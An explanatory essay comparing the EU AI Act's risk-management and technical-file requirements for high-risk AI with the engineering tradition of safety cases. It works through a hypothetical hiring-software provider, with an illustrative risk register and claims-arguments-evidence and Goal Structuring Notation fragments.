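# EU AI Act compliance documentation compared with AI safety cases

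## The two kinds of document and where they come from

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets rules for artificial intelligence according to the risk a system poses. For the riskier uses, companies will have to follow a set process for managing those risks and record the work in a technical file, which authorities can ask to see. This file comes from the law on selling products. The safety case is an older kind of document that comes from British engineering and the licensing of reactors and oil platforms. In a safety case, whoever builds or runs something dangerous uses evidence to argue that it is safe enough for a stated use in a stated place. Regulators want both documents for largely the same reason, which is to find out before a system goes into use whether it is likely to hurt anyone.

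### High-risk systems and their providers

The Act bans a few practices and leaves most AI systems alone or under light transparency duties. The high-risk tier falls between these and has the strictest rules for AI that a company may still sell. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's text of the Act that includes this year's changes, sets out two ways a system can qualify as high-risk.

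An AI system can be high-risk under the EU AI Act in two ways. The first is that it is a product covered by one of the EU laws in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product, and that law already requires an outside assessor to check the product on health or safety grounds. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026) gives the MRI scanner as an example, and laws on the same list cover lifts, toys and pressure equipment. The second is through Annex III, a list of uses that includes marking students' work, filtering job applications, scoring creditworthiness, pricing health insurance, ranking emergency calls, helping officials examine asylum claims, and remote biometric identification.

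A system listed in Annex III does not count as high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The company makes that judgement itself, but it must document its reasons and register the system. A listed system that profiles people always counts as high-risk.

Most of the duties fall on the provider, which is the company or public body that develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The duties apply even if the provider is based outside the Union or offers the system for free. A hospital that buys an AI scanner, or an employer that uses hiring software, is a deployer and has fewer duties.

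### The path to market

Once the high-risk rules apply, a company that wants to sell software for ranking job applicants will need a risk management system under Article 9, which is a process for finding, estimating and reducing risks throughout the software's life. Firms often record this process in a risk register, a table of risks with their ratings, measures and owners, though the Act does not use the term. The company must also draw up the technical file before the first sale and keep it current. Under Article 11, the file must demonstrate that the system meets the Act's requirements and give authorities enough information to check this. Annex IV lists the minimum contents, which smaller firms may supply on a simplified form.

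The system then undergoes a conformity assessment, which checks that it meets those requirements. The provider carries this out alone for hiring software and everything else in Annex III except biometrics. For biometrics, the provider must bring in a notified body (an outside organisation that a member state has designated for such checks) unless it has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's common specifications. Scanners and lifts follow the assessment procedure in their own product law, which then also covers the AI requirements.

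The provider then signs an EU declaration of conformity, which makes it responsible for compliance. It affixes the CE marking, registers the system if it falls under Annex III, and may start selling. A national authority can later ask the provider to demonstrate conformity, and the provider must repeat the assessment if the system is substantially modified. Normally, though, no authority approves the hiring software before it is sold, and the first employer may start using it before anyone outside the company has read the file.

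The AI Act applies ordinary EU product-safety law to software. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) describes the Act as a module of the New Legislative Framework, the product-safety scheme the EU put in place in 2008. The framework's market surveillance rules also cover AI systems, because officials are to read "product" in the general regulation as including them. The Act keeps the framework's division of labour too. As the European Commission's *Scope and objectives* explains, the legislation sets the results a provider must achieve and leaves the technical means to standards and codes of practice. A provider that follows a harmonised standard, meaning a European standard with a reference in the EU's Official Journal, has a presumption of conformity on the points the standard covers.

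The EU could have required a public authority to evaluate and authorise AI systems, the model used for medicines. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) points out that the Act does not rely on this model, and calls the Act a marriage between product safety and the protection of fundamental rights. Protecting those rights adds a difficulty that lifts and pressure vessels do not raise. The maker of the hiring software must deal with discrimination as well as injury, and engineers have far less practice in saying how much discrimination is acceptable.

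### When the duties start

As of December 2026, no provider has to comply with the high-risk requirements. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which officials call the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them a few days beforehand. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The regulation's preamble attributes the postponement to delays in producing standards and setting up national authorities, which had made compliance cost more than expected.

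The standards have been slow to arrive. The Commission asked the European standards bodies for them in May 2023, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an implementation timeline that its research service updated in October 2026. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first harmonised standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the others are still in development. So there is no stock of mandatory files to read, and anyone who compares the file with a safety case has to work mostly from the legal text and drafts.

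The 2026 amendment also reduced the number of companies that will ever have to write a file. Machinery has moved to a part of Annex I where only a few of the Act's articles apply, and the Commission must add matching AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation by August 2028. For other regulated products, the Commission can limit particular duties, such as risk management and documentation, where the product's own law protects people equally well. A provider that has lawfully sold even one unit of a type and model before the start date may keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements, as long as its design does not change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities lose this exemption on 2 August 2030.

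General-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, come under a different chapter, which has applied since August 2025. The most capable are classed as "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". The law presumes that a model is this capable once its training has used more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (elementary calculations). The Act, as Osborne Clarke reproduces it, lets a provider contest the label with "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that its model poses no such risk. Otherwise the provider must evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The model itself needs no Annex IV file or CE marking. Providers can instead rely on a code of practice, whose signatories send the Commission's AI Office a Model Report before release.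 If the hiring company builds its software on another company's language model, the hiring company has the high-risk duties and the model's maker has the others.

### What a safety case is

The most widely used definition of a safety case comes from a 2007 UK Ministry of Defence standard. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) quote it at the start of *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, their review of safety cases for AI. It defines a safety case as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", which must make a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" that a system is safe "for a given application ...".

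A safety case cannot support a claim that a system is safe without specifying the task and location. *Autonomous Systems' Safety Cases for use in UK Nuclear Environments* (2023) gives the example of robots on nuclear sites, where analysing a robot's behaviour is not enough without considering what it is doing and where. A safe system may still carry some risk. British regulators apply the principle that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable". Those responsible may stop reducing a risk when the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the gain, but some risks are so high that they are unacceptable in all but exceptional circumstances.

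*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes a safety case from similar documents by the kind of claim it concludes with. The conclusion must be about an outcome, namely that the system does not pose unacceptable risk. A safety case may also include claims about the product, such as "the design follows the standard", and about the process, such as "we tested it with the best available methods", but its author must explain why the standard and the tests are enough to support the conclusion. A collection of relevant information or a checklist of good practice does not qualify as a safety case.

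The paper also sketches a safety case for a large AI model. The main objective is to keep the model's chance of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths below one in ten million per year. The argument is that the model lacks the abilities it would need to cause one. The evidence consists of test results, reports from outside teams that tried to draw dangerous behaviour out of the model, and a forecast of how much users could improve it after release. The scope records who gets access, and on what assumptions. If the model improves by more than the forecast allowed, the case lapses and the developer has to write another. The paper explicitly does not claim that such a case would be good enough, and one might hesitate because a list of failed test tasks falls far short of showing that the risk is below one in ten million.

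### From reactors to language models

Feakins and colleagues date the first formal use of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965, the year of the Nuclear Installations Act, which governs the licensing of nuclear sites. Elsewhere, in energy, petrochemicals and transport, assurance at that time mostly meant following specific design rules. According to Buhl and colleagues, a run of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s led critics to object that these rules gave developers little reason to examine the safety of their own systems as a whole, so a company could follow every rule and still miss a hazard specific to its own plant.

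The Piper Alpha disaster did more than any other accident to spread the safety case in Britain. On 6 July 1988, leaking gas exploded on the North Sea oil and gas platform, and the explosions and fire killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, recommended in 1990 that every offshore operator be required to submit a safety case to the regulator. The Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 1992 made this law. They shifted responsibility to operators, who had to work out what could go wrong on their own platforms and explain why their precautions were sufficient. The defence, aerospace and, more recently, self-driving car industries have also adopted safety cases.

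*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, March 2024) extended the method to advanced AI. It proposes that a developer first define the AI systems and supporting infrastructure it wants to deploy, and the setting. The developer should then name the outcomes it considers unacceptable, justify its assumptions about the setting, divide the whole into smaller systems, and argue that neither these systems nor their interactions are likely enough to cause a catastrophe to rule out deployment. The paper gives 0.1% over the deployment period as an example threshold. Its arguments fall into four families: the AI is incapable of the harm, outside controls would stop it, the AI is capable of the harm but behaves reliably, or other AI systems that have earned trust vouch for it. Buhl and colleagues published a proposal for companies and regulators in October. According to Feakins and colleagues,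 the UK's AI Security Institute started a research programme on safety cases the same year, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind wrote them into their safety policies.

Feakins and colleagues, who come from safety engineering, think AI safety cases have lost part of the original method. Engineers start a safety case at the design stage and maintain it until the system is retired. AI safety cases mostly begin when the model is finished, and the argument for release is that tests found nothing dangerous. Feakins and colleagues counter that aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, and not merely because test flights went safely. The criticism is fair to Clymer and colleagues, who consider only deployment decisions, but a little less fair to Buhl and colleagues, who mention safety cases that begin before development and continue through a system's life. Article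 9, which requires a continuous process over the whole lifecycle, is closer to the older tradition on this point than much of the AI literature is. The AI literature also deals chiefly with catastrophes, whereas the Act covers harms such as unfair hiring tools. An argument of the same form about fairness would be called an assurance case, which is the broader term.

The two documents draw on much of the same information. The Act defines "risk" as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and Feakins and colleagues use the same definition, taken from an international standard. Both kinds of work start with what could go wrong and end with residual risk, the risk that remains after every measure. Safety engineers keep a hazard log much like a risk register, but they use it as input to an argument that explains and justifies what they did.

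Suppose the hiring company's file records that staff tested the ranking on past applications, found that it scored women lower, then retrained the model and tested again until the gap fell below a limit they had set in advance. All of this may be accurate, but a reader could still ask why that limit was the right one, or whether next year's applicants will resemble last year's. In a safety case, the author has to answer those questions. It is harder to tell whether the Act obliges the provider to answer them, and so how far the file's record of what the provider did differs from a reasoned conclusion that the result is safe. Article 11 requires the file to demonstrate compliance with the Act's requirements, including the one in Article 9 that the residual risk "is judged to be acceptable".

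## The view that the Act's file is the right demonstration

A defender of product-safety law would ask the hiring company to show in its technical file that it did what the law requires, not to argue from scratch that its software is safe. On this view, how much risk the public should bear is a political question, and a company with something to sell is the wrong party to settle it. Elected legislators settle it by writing requirements into law. Engineers, officials and consumer groups then turn those requirements into technical standards that a trained person can check.

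The view rests on two premises: that a system which meets the Act's requirements is safe enough to sell, and that this system meets them. The legislature vouches for the first premise once for all providers, so each provider has to establish only the second. Anyone writing a safety case has to make the whole argument each time, including what counts as safe enough.

The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against EU institutions, traces this division of work to the "New Approach" of 1985, which limited EU product legislation to essential requirements and left the detail to standards. In CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), a notice from the two main European standards bodies, the consumer organisation ANEC welcomes the first AI standard produced under this arrangement for "translating legal requirements into practical processes which can be verified".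 ANEC expects it to protect people better against unsafe, unfair or misleading AI.

The view is most convincing where the law leaves the provider little to decide. Article 9 leaves it rather a lot.

### What Article 9 makes a provider do

In the amended text that Osborne Clarke reproduce, Article 9 sets out a cycle of steps. The provider first identifies the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights from the system's intended use. The hiring-software company might list the risk that its software ranks women below equally good men, or misreads foreign degrees. It then estimates and evaluates the risks, including those from foreseeable misuse, such as an employer rejecting everyone outside the top twenty without opening their applications. Once the software is on sale, the company must also evaluate any further risks that customer data may reveal. It must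 also adopt measures against the risks it finds.

The drafting is slightly loose on that last step. Article 9(2)(b) requires the provider to evaluate risks from foreseeable misuse, but point (d), which covers the measures, refers only to the risks from intended use. Article 9(5) refers more broadly to all the risks "identified and evaluated" in the process, and that wording probably prevails.

Article 9(3) sets a more important limit by restricting the whole article to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce or eliminate through the system's design or development, or by supplying adequate technical information. This is a sensible limit on what one company has to do, but it also lets a provider finish the process without assessing a danger that it cannot reduce. If most large employers in a city bought the same ranking software, an applicant with a low score could be shut out of all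 of them, and no feature of the software would obviously prevent it. The provider could plausibly leave this out of its risk management, but a safety case for the claim that the software is acceptably safe in that city would have to include it, because a risk that nobody can reduce still adds to the total risk.

For covered risks, Article 9(5) sets an order of measures. The provider first eliminates or reduces each risk through design, as far as technically feasible. It then adds controls, where appropriate, for the risks it cannot eliminate, and gives deployers information and, if they need it, training. So a provider cannot rely on a warning in the manual in place of a fix it could have built. The provider also has to consider how the measures affect each other. Retraining the software to close the gap between men and women might make it less accurate overall, and Article 9(4) calls for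 "an appropriate balance" without specifying one. After these steps, the residual risk from each hazard, and from the system as a whole, must be "judged to be acceptable".

Before the sale, the company must test the software against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that it has defined in advance and that suit the intended purpose. Article 9(8) does not define "probabilistic", but one natural reading is that a threshold combines a limit with a level of confidence. Suppose the company wants 95% confidence that the software shortlists women at a rate no more than 3 percentage points below that of equally qualified men. If the software shortlists about 20% of applicants, and the company tests *n* applications from each sex, the margin of error on the gap is roughly 1.96 × √(2 × 0.2 × 0.8 / *n*). With 1,000 applications from each sex, the margin is 3.5 points, so even a measured gap of zero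 would not show that the software meets the limit with that confidence. With 10,000, the margin is 1.1 points, so a measured gap below about 1.9 points would be enough.

Setting the threshold beforehand stops the company from choosing one to fit its result, which is a strength of the Act. However, the company still chooses the figures of 3 points and 95%.

The Act prescribes no layout for recording this work. Many companies would use a risk register, and one row of it might look like this, with invented scores and the fields listed downwards:

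| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Risk | Software ranks women below equally qualified men |
| Cause | Past hiring decisions in the training data favoured men |
| Likelihood and severity before measures | 4 out of 5 and 4 out of 5 |
| Initial rating | 16 out of 25 |
| Measures | Retrain on rebalanced data; test every release; warn employers in the instructions |
| Likelihood and severity after measures | 2 out of 5 and 4 out of 5 |
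| Residual rating | 8 out of 25, acceptable |
| Owner and next review | Head of data science, March 2028 |

An official can quickly check a row like this for completeness, since it names the risk, the measures and the person responsible. But the row gives no reason for the drop in likelihood from 4 to 2, so a reader would have to find the test reports and work out whether they support it. The scores are rankings rather than quantities, so a rating of 16 does not mean twice the risk of an 8. A register also handles risks one at a time, whereas Article 9(5) covers the overall residual risk as well. Twenty independent risks that each have a 2% chance of occurring in a year give about a one in three chance of at least one occurring, even if each is marked "acceptable".

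### What goes into the file

The register, or whatever the company uses instead, supports one of the nine points that the technical file must cover. This table sorts the nine points listed in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex IV* by whether they require description or reasons.

| Point | What the provider supplies | Description or reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intended purpose, versions, hardware, user interface, instructions for use | Description |
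| 2 | Development methods, design, architecture, data, human oversight, planned changes, test reports, cybersecurity | Mostly description; 2(b) calls for rationale, assumptions and trade-offs, and 2(e) for an assessment of the oversight needed |
| 3 | Capabilities and limits, accuracy for particular groups, foreseeable unintended outcomes and sources of risk | Description, drawing on analysis |
| 4 | Why the performance metrics suit the system | Reasoning |
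| 5 | The risk management system under Article 9 | Description |
| 6 | Relevant changes through the system's life | Description |
| 7 | Harmonised standards applied or, if there are none, the solutions adopted to meet the requirements | Description |
| 8 | The EU declaration of conformity | A conclusion without reasons |
| 9 | The system for evaluating performance after sale, including the monitoring plan | Description |

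Point 2(b) comes closest to what a safety engineer would want. The provider has to give its key design choices, "including the rationale and assumptions made", and its assumptions about the people on whom customers will use the system. It must also say what the system is designed to optimise for and what trade-offs it made to meet the Act's requirements. For instance, the hiring company would have to explain why it trained the software to predict managers' ratings rather than how long recruits stayed. If it assumed that next year's applicants will resemble last year's, the file should say so. A critical reader can then challenge the assumption, but Annex IV does not expressly require the company to defend it.

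Point 4 requires the provider to describe why its metrics are appropriate, but a metric is only the thing measured, here the gap in shortlisting rates. Nothing in the annex expressly requires the provider to justify the limit of 3 points. Similarly, point 5 requires a detailed description of the risk management system, but a company could describe its procedures at length without explaining why it found the remaining risk acceptable.

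However, Annex IV is only a minimum, and Article 11 requires the file to demonstrate compliance with all the requirements for the system. These include test thresholds that suit the intended purpose, so a strict official could still insist on reasons for the 3 points. Insisting on reasons would be harder for residual risk, because Article 9(5) can be read in two ways. It may require only that somebody judged the risk acceptable, in which case a signed minute of the meeting would demonstrate compliance. Or it may require the judgement to be sound, in which case the file would need reasons good enough to persuade a sceptical reader, and that part would look a lot like a safety case. No court has yet chosen between these readings, since the duty starts only in December 2027.

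Even on the stricter reading, the file's conclusion is that the system complies with the Act, while a safety case's conclusion is that the system is acceptably safe. This difference will not matter to someone who trusts that the legislature made compliance and acceptable safety coincide.

### Quality systems and standards

Besides the file for each system, Article 17 requires the provider to have a quality management system, a set of written policies and procedures for the whole organisation. These must cover, among other things, design control, testing, data management, risk management, incident reporting, record-keeping and the responsibilities of managers and staff. The provider can scale the effort to its size as long as it keeps the necessary rigour. The reasoning, as in factories, is that an organisation with sound procedures tends to make sound products, and that an auditor can check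 the procedures without being able to make the product.

Quality management is also the only subject on which providers have a harmonised standard so far. CEN and CENELEC adopted that standard, EN 18286, on 12 July 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as applicable to any sector and part of a broader suite of standards. According to Digital Policy Alert, a service that tracks regulation, the standard became applicable on 14 October, after the Official Journal published a Commission decision that refers to it. The Commission announced the reference five days later, as Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) reports.

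The legal benefit of following EN 18286 is not entirely clear. Article 40(1) gives a presumption of conformity with the requirements for the system itself, in Articles 8 to 15, but does not mention the quality management duty in Article 17. The amended Article 40(2), however, refers to a presumption for both sets of rules. Before the standard was final, adamleonsmith wrote in the newsletter *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that it would "hopefully" confer the presumption for Article 17. The same newsletter explains that Europe needed a new standard because the existing international one, ISO/IEC 42001, did not fully match the Act, as the AI Office indicated in May 2024.

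EN 18286 covers how a company organises its work, whatever the answer on Article 17. Until the other standards are ready, the middle part of the product-safety argument is largely missing. The legislature has written requirements and providers will eventually write files, but for most of the requirements nobody has yet agreed on what a trained person should check.

If a provider has applied no harmonised standards, point 7 of Annex IV requires it to describe in detail how it met the Act's requirements. If the Commission fills a gap with its own common specifications, a provider that does not follow them must "duly justify" that its solution is at least as good. The Act therefore requires more explanation from providers that do not use official standards or specifications, and hardly any of these exist yet. The first files may need to contain more reasoning than later ones, which suits advocates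 of safety cases better than defenders of the file.

The delay has drawn attention to who writes the standards. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that on 27 November 2026 the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to be more open about the process. Much of the file's appeal is that elected legislators set the level of safety, but the Act contains no figure for how large a gap between men and women is tolerable. If a figure ever appears, it may well be in a standard drawn up by unelected experts. The Commission also wants to replace the 2012 regulation that governs harmonised standards, according to Adach's *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (2026).

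The Commission also has to draw up the simplified form for smaller firms, which notified bodies must accept. The 2026 amendment extended the form to "small mid-caps", roughly companies with fewer than 750 employees. A good form could help, since a small company would explain more in response to "Why did you choose this limit?" than under a general duty to demonstrate compliance, but it would explain less on a form made mostly of tick-boxes.

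### Systems that comply and still present a risk

Under Article 82, if a national authority evaluates a high-risk system and finds that it complies with the Act but still presents a risk to health, safety, fundamental rights or another public interest, the authority must make the company remove that risk. The member state tells the Commission, which decides whether the measure was justified. Other EU product laws have similar clauses.

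The first premise of the product-safety argument was that a system which meets the requirements is safe enough to sell. Article 82 shows that the legislature did not think this was always true. A defender can answer that it is nearly always true, and that a sensible law provides for the exceptions. That is a fair answer for lifts, whose makers have learned from more than a century of accidents, but it is weaker for hiring software because nobody yet knows how rare the exceptions will be.

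Article 82 also helps interpret Article 9(5). The Act takes its definition of a system "presenting a risk" from the EU's general market surveillance regulation, where it means that the system could cause harm beyond what people consider "reasonable and acceptable" for its purpose. If Article 9(5) required the residual risk to be acceptable in fact, few systems could satisfy it and still present a risk in this sense. The two provisions fit together more easily if a provider can comply by making an honest but mistaken judgement. This inference is not conclusive, because the danger might be one that Article 9(3) excludes or that nobody could have foreseen. Still, it supports the view that a file can be complete even if its conclusion about risk is wrong.

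Article 9(5) does not specify who must make the judgement, though in practice it will be the provider. It also does not specify how much risk is acceptable. *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Ebers, 2024) uses a list by the legal scholar Cary Coglianese to set out four aims regulators can have: eliminating all risk, reducing it to an acceptable level, reducing it until the cost becomes unbearable, or balancing the reduction against its cost. Ebers thinks the Act's stated aim is the last of these. However, the word "acceptable" in Article 9(5) matches the second aim, and "technically feasible" is close to another. A hiring company that had cut the gap to 3 points, and could cut it to 2 by spending another million euros, could not tell from the text whether it had to.

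Ebers also doubts that the notion of acceptable risk suits fundamental rights, because conduct either violates a right or does not. This seems overstated, because even if an act of discrimination is simply unlawful, the chance that a ranking will lead to one varies, and a company can reduce it. His criticism of the evidence behind the Act is stronger. The Commission relied heavily on public consultations when it drafted the law, and acknowledged that good evidence of harm from AI was scarce. According to Ebers, neither the Act's preamble nor any accompanying document explains how the legislators applied their criteria to choose the areas in Annex III. Legislators often have to act before good statistics are available, and they may have chosen well, but with so little evidence the first premise, as applied to AI, is closer to an informed guess than to an established finding.

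### What the auditors missed at PIP

In the best-known failure of European product certification, the paperwork looked fine. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer, filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel described in its documents. TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, had been assessing the company's quality system since 1997, but it announced its visits in advance, which gave staff time to hide the evidence. French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010. By then, surgeons around the world had given the implants to hundreds of thousands of women.

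Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her implants removed, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. She argued that delivery notes and invoices would have shown that PIP was not using the approved silicone. In February 2017, the EU's Court of Justice held in *Schmitt* (C-219/15) that the medical devices directive of the time gave notified bodies no general duty to make surprise visits, examine the devices or look through business records. But it said a notified body with evidence of a possible defect had to take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations. The court left it to national law whether a patient could claim damages from a body that culpably failed in its duties.

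So an assessor could meet its ordinary duties without examining an implant. The EU now requires notified bodies to audit medical device manufacturers without warning at least once every five years. The hiring company would face less scrutiny than PIP did, since no outside body has to assess its software before sale.

The PIP scandal supports the argument for safety cases only a little. A safety case for the implants would have included the claim that PIP filled them with medical gel, and a careful author would have needed evidence, perhaps purchase records matched against the number of implants sold. A reader might have noticed if these were missing. But PIP deceived its auditors for years and could have forged the records too. The scandal shows that somebody has to compare the document with the product, whichever kind it is. For software, that means authorities running their own tests instead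 of only reading the company's.

### Comparability and cost

Defenders of the file answer these doubts by pointing out that every file covers the same nine points. An official who has read ten files for hiring software will know where to look in the eleventh, and will notice if the accuracy figures for older applicants are missing. The author of a safety case chooses how to divide up the argument, so two good cases for similar products might have little in common. The shared format also helps honest companies see what the authorities expect and what their competitors have to do.

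For now, the files will be comparable mainly in their headings. One provider may measure fairness by shortlisting rates and another by how often the software wrongly rejects good candidates. Both can explain under point 4 why their metric is appropriate, but readers still could not tell which product is fairer. The Act requires the Commission to encourage common benchmarks for accuracy and robustness. If these and the missing standards arrive, the reply will be much stronger.

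The other practical reply concerns cost. According to Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*, the Commission estimates that compliance will cost an extra €23,850 to €40,400 per system for certain high-risk systems. This is a forecast, since no provider has yet had to meet the requirements. The sum would be trivial for a large bank but might matter to a start-up with several products. A defender can argue that if the file already costs this much, an additional duty to argue for safety would need to prevent a good deal of harm to be worth it.

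Many critics think the existing burden is too high. The European Commission (2025) presented its proposed Digital Omnibus as part of a programme to "lighten the regulatory burdens" on people, businesses and administrations. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026) complains that the Omnibus did not go far enough. She criticises the Act for overregulation and excessive demands on high-risk systems, and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". In her view, Brussels mostly gave itself more time. Someone who agrees with her is unlikely to welcome a proposal to require a safety case in addition to the file.

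But a high burden does not mean that the file contains the right things. A company could spend €40,000 describing its hardware, interface and software versions, and very little examining whether its limit for unfairness makes sense. One could address the complaint about burden by cutting the description and keeping the reasons.

Ebers, who wrote his paper with support from CCIA Europe, a technology trade association, wants the Act to let AI's benefits be weighed against its risks. He objects that it considers only the risks. His example is a medical device that uses a neural network, which may be more accurate than a simpler program but harder for doctors to understand. Under the EU's medical devices regulation, a manufacturer can have a risk accepted by showing that the benefits outweigh it. Ebers finds it unclear whether the AI Act allows the same trade-off for the network's opacity. A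 manufacturer that wanted to rely on it would have to set out the benefit, the risk and why one outweighs the other, and few of the nine points in Annex IV offer an obvious place to do so.

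## The view that safety has to be argued

Advocates of safety cases would ask why the likelihood in the hiring company's risk register fell to 2 after retraining and not to 3. The company presumably has test results, and they may be good, but unless it writes down how they support a score of 2, nobody can check its reasoning for mistakes.

Suppose the file includes a note that the training data came from 40 employers. One reader may take this to mean that the software will work for new customers, and another may think it only records where the data came from. If the company writes that the software will treat women fairly when new customers use it *because* those 40 employers are typical of its buyers, both readers can check whether the employers are typical, and they might find that 35 of the 40 are banks.

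Adler and Klaes (2022), in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, make a similar complaint about safety standards for machinery. An auditor can check that a manufacturer has taken every step in a standard, but the standard leaves implicit why those steps make a machine safe. This does little harm while machines resemble the ones the standard's writers had in mind, such as a press that stops when someone crosses a light barrier. But the manufacturer of a robot that predicts where people will walk and steers around them could follow every step without noticing that the old reasoning no longer holds.

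For the most critical safety functions, the standards aim for a failure rate between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 demands. In 2022, machine-learning models typically misclassified between one in ten and one in a thousand cases on common tasks, even after developers had applied many of the usual precautions. A table of approved precautions would not close that gap, so the manufacturer has to explain why the whole machine is safe even though the model inside it makes mistakes, perhaps because a second sensor catches them.

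Buhl and colleagues add that explicit reasoning lets reviewers find gaps, see which conclusions fail if a safeguard stops working, and trace a disagreement to a particular step. *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases*, a collection of views on the forum LessWrong, includes a suggestion by Lucas Teixeira and colleagues that safety cases could help basic researchers, applied scientists and policymakers work together. It also includes the worry that people who write a safety case get into the habit of arguing that their model is safe.

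### From the top claim down

A usable top claim names the system, its use, the setting and the amount of harm the author considers tolerable. "The software is fair" is too vague to challenge. The hiring company might instead claim that when mid-sized German employers use version 3 to shortlist applicants for office jobs, women's shortlisting rate is at most 3 percentage points below that of equally qualified men.

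Buhl and colleagues note that regulators usually set objectives such as the 3-point limit, and that if the developer sets them, reviewers should assess that choice too. Other industries often add a second, lower limit, below which a risk needs no further work.

The author then splits the top claim into smaller claims that are easier to support. Each split needs a warrant, the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's term for the reason that justifies moving from the grounds to the conclusion. Most mistakes are likely to be in the warrants, because a split can look complete and still leave something out.

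The company could split the argument by hazard and argue separately that the software does not rank women too low, does not misread foreign degrees, and does not lead employers to reject people unseen. In the warrant, it has to explain why the list is complete and why the separate limits add up to a tolerable total. If the hazards have probabilities of at most *r*<sub>1</sub>, *r*<sub>2</sub>, …, *r*<sub>n</sub>, the probability that at least one occurs is at most *r*<sub>1</sub> + *r*<sub>2</sub> + … + *r*<sub>n</sub>, whether or not they are independent. A company that will tolerate a 10% chance of a serious incident in a year and has found five hazards can allow 2% for each.

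A split by component would cover the part that reads CVs, the model that scores them and the screen that employers see. The warrant for this split has to address interactions between the components. The CV-reading component might leave dates blank when a career has a gap, which does no harm by itself. The scoring model might treat blank dates as a sign of carelessness, which hardly matters while blanks are rare. Together, the two would mark down women who have taken maternity leave.

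The company could also split by phase, into training, release and use. Feakins and colleagues distrust taking this as far as a separate "pretraining safety case" for a large AI model, because early decisions affect everything that follows. That seems more a reason to give a better warrant than to avoid the split.

Each branch ends in evidence, such as a test report, a proof, a survey of experts or a record of what happened in use. The author also has to state the assumptions under which the evidence counts. Adler and Klaes give the example of a factory component that uses an infrared camera to detect workers. It works only if workers' body heat is visible through their clothes. No other component can ensure this, so the assumption becomes a restriction on use, and the factory may have to limit what its workers wear.

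They propose that each supplier write a case for its own component, stating what the component guarantees and what it needs from others. The manufacturer then combines these cases. They also recommend attaching a measurement to each important assumption, so that someone can check it after the sale. If the hiring company assumes that next year's applicants will resemble last year's, for example, it could track applicants' ages and degrees each month and review the case when they start to differ from last year's.

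### The same fragment in two notations

Authors can write all this as ordinary prose, but many draw it as a diagram. The two most common notations both date from the 1990s. Claims-arguments-evidence (CAE) comes from Adelard, a London consultancy, and Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) from the University of York. Here is part of the hiring company's case in CAE, with invented test results and with each item supporting the one it is indented under:

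- Claim 1: When mid-sized German employers use version 3 to shortlist applicants for office jobs, women's rate is at most 3 points below that of equally qualified men.
  - Argument 1: The gap stays within the limit if it is within the limit at release and the company corrects any growth in time.
    - Claim 1.1: At release, the gap is at most 3 points.
      - Argument 1.1: The test applications resemble those that customers receive, and managers' past ratings measure qualification fairly, so the gap in the test is a good estimate of the real one.
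        - Evidence 1.1: In a test on 10,000 applications from each sex, the gap was 1.2 points, with a margin of error of 1.1.
    - Claim 1.2: The company would notice and correct a growing gap before it passed 3 points.
      - Argument 1.2: Staff need two weeks to correct the software, and the alarm gives them longer than that.
        - Evidence 1.2: In a trial with data that grew steadily more biased, the alarm went off four weeks before the gap reached 3 points.

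In GSN, claims become goals, the split becomes a strategy and evidence becomes a solution. Context, assumptions and justifications get boxes of their own, attached to the item they qualify:

- Goal G1: Women's shortlisting rate is at most 3 points below that of equally qualified men.
  - Context C1: Version 3, which mid-sized German employers use to shortlist applicants for office jobs.
  - Strategy S1: Argue separately about release and later use.
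    - Justification J1: The gap stays within the limit if it is within the limit at release and the company corrects any growth in time.
    - Goal G2: At release, the gap is at most 3 points.
      - Assumption A1: The test applications resemble those that customers receive.
      - Assumption A2: Managers' past ratings measure qualification fairly.
      - Solution Sn1: The test on 10,000 applications from each sex.
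    - Goal G3: The company would notice and correct a growing gap before it passed 3 points.
      - Assumption A3: Staff can correct the software within two weeks.
      - Solution Sn2: The alarm trial.

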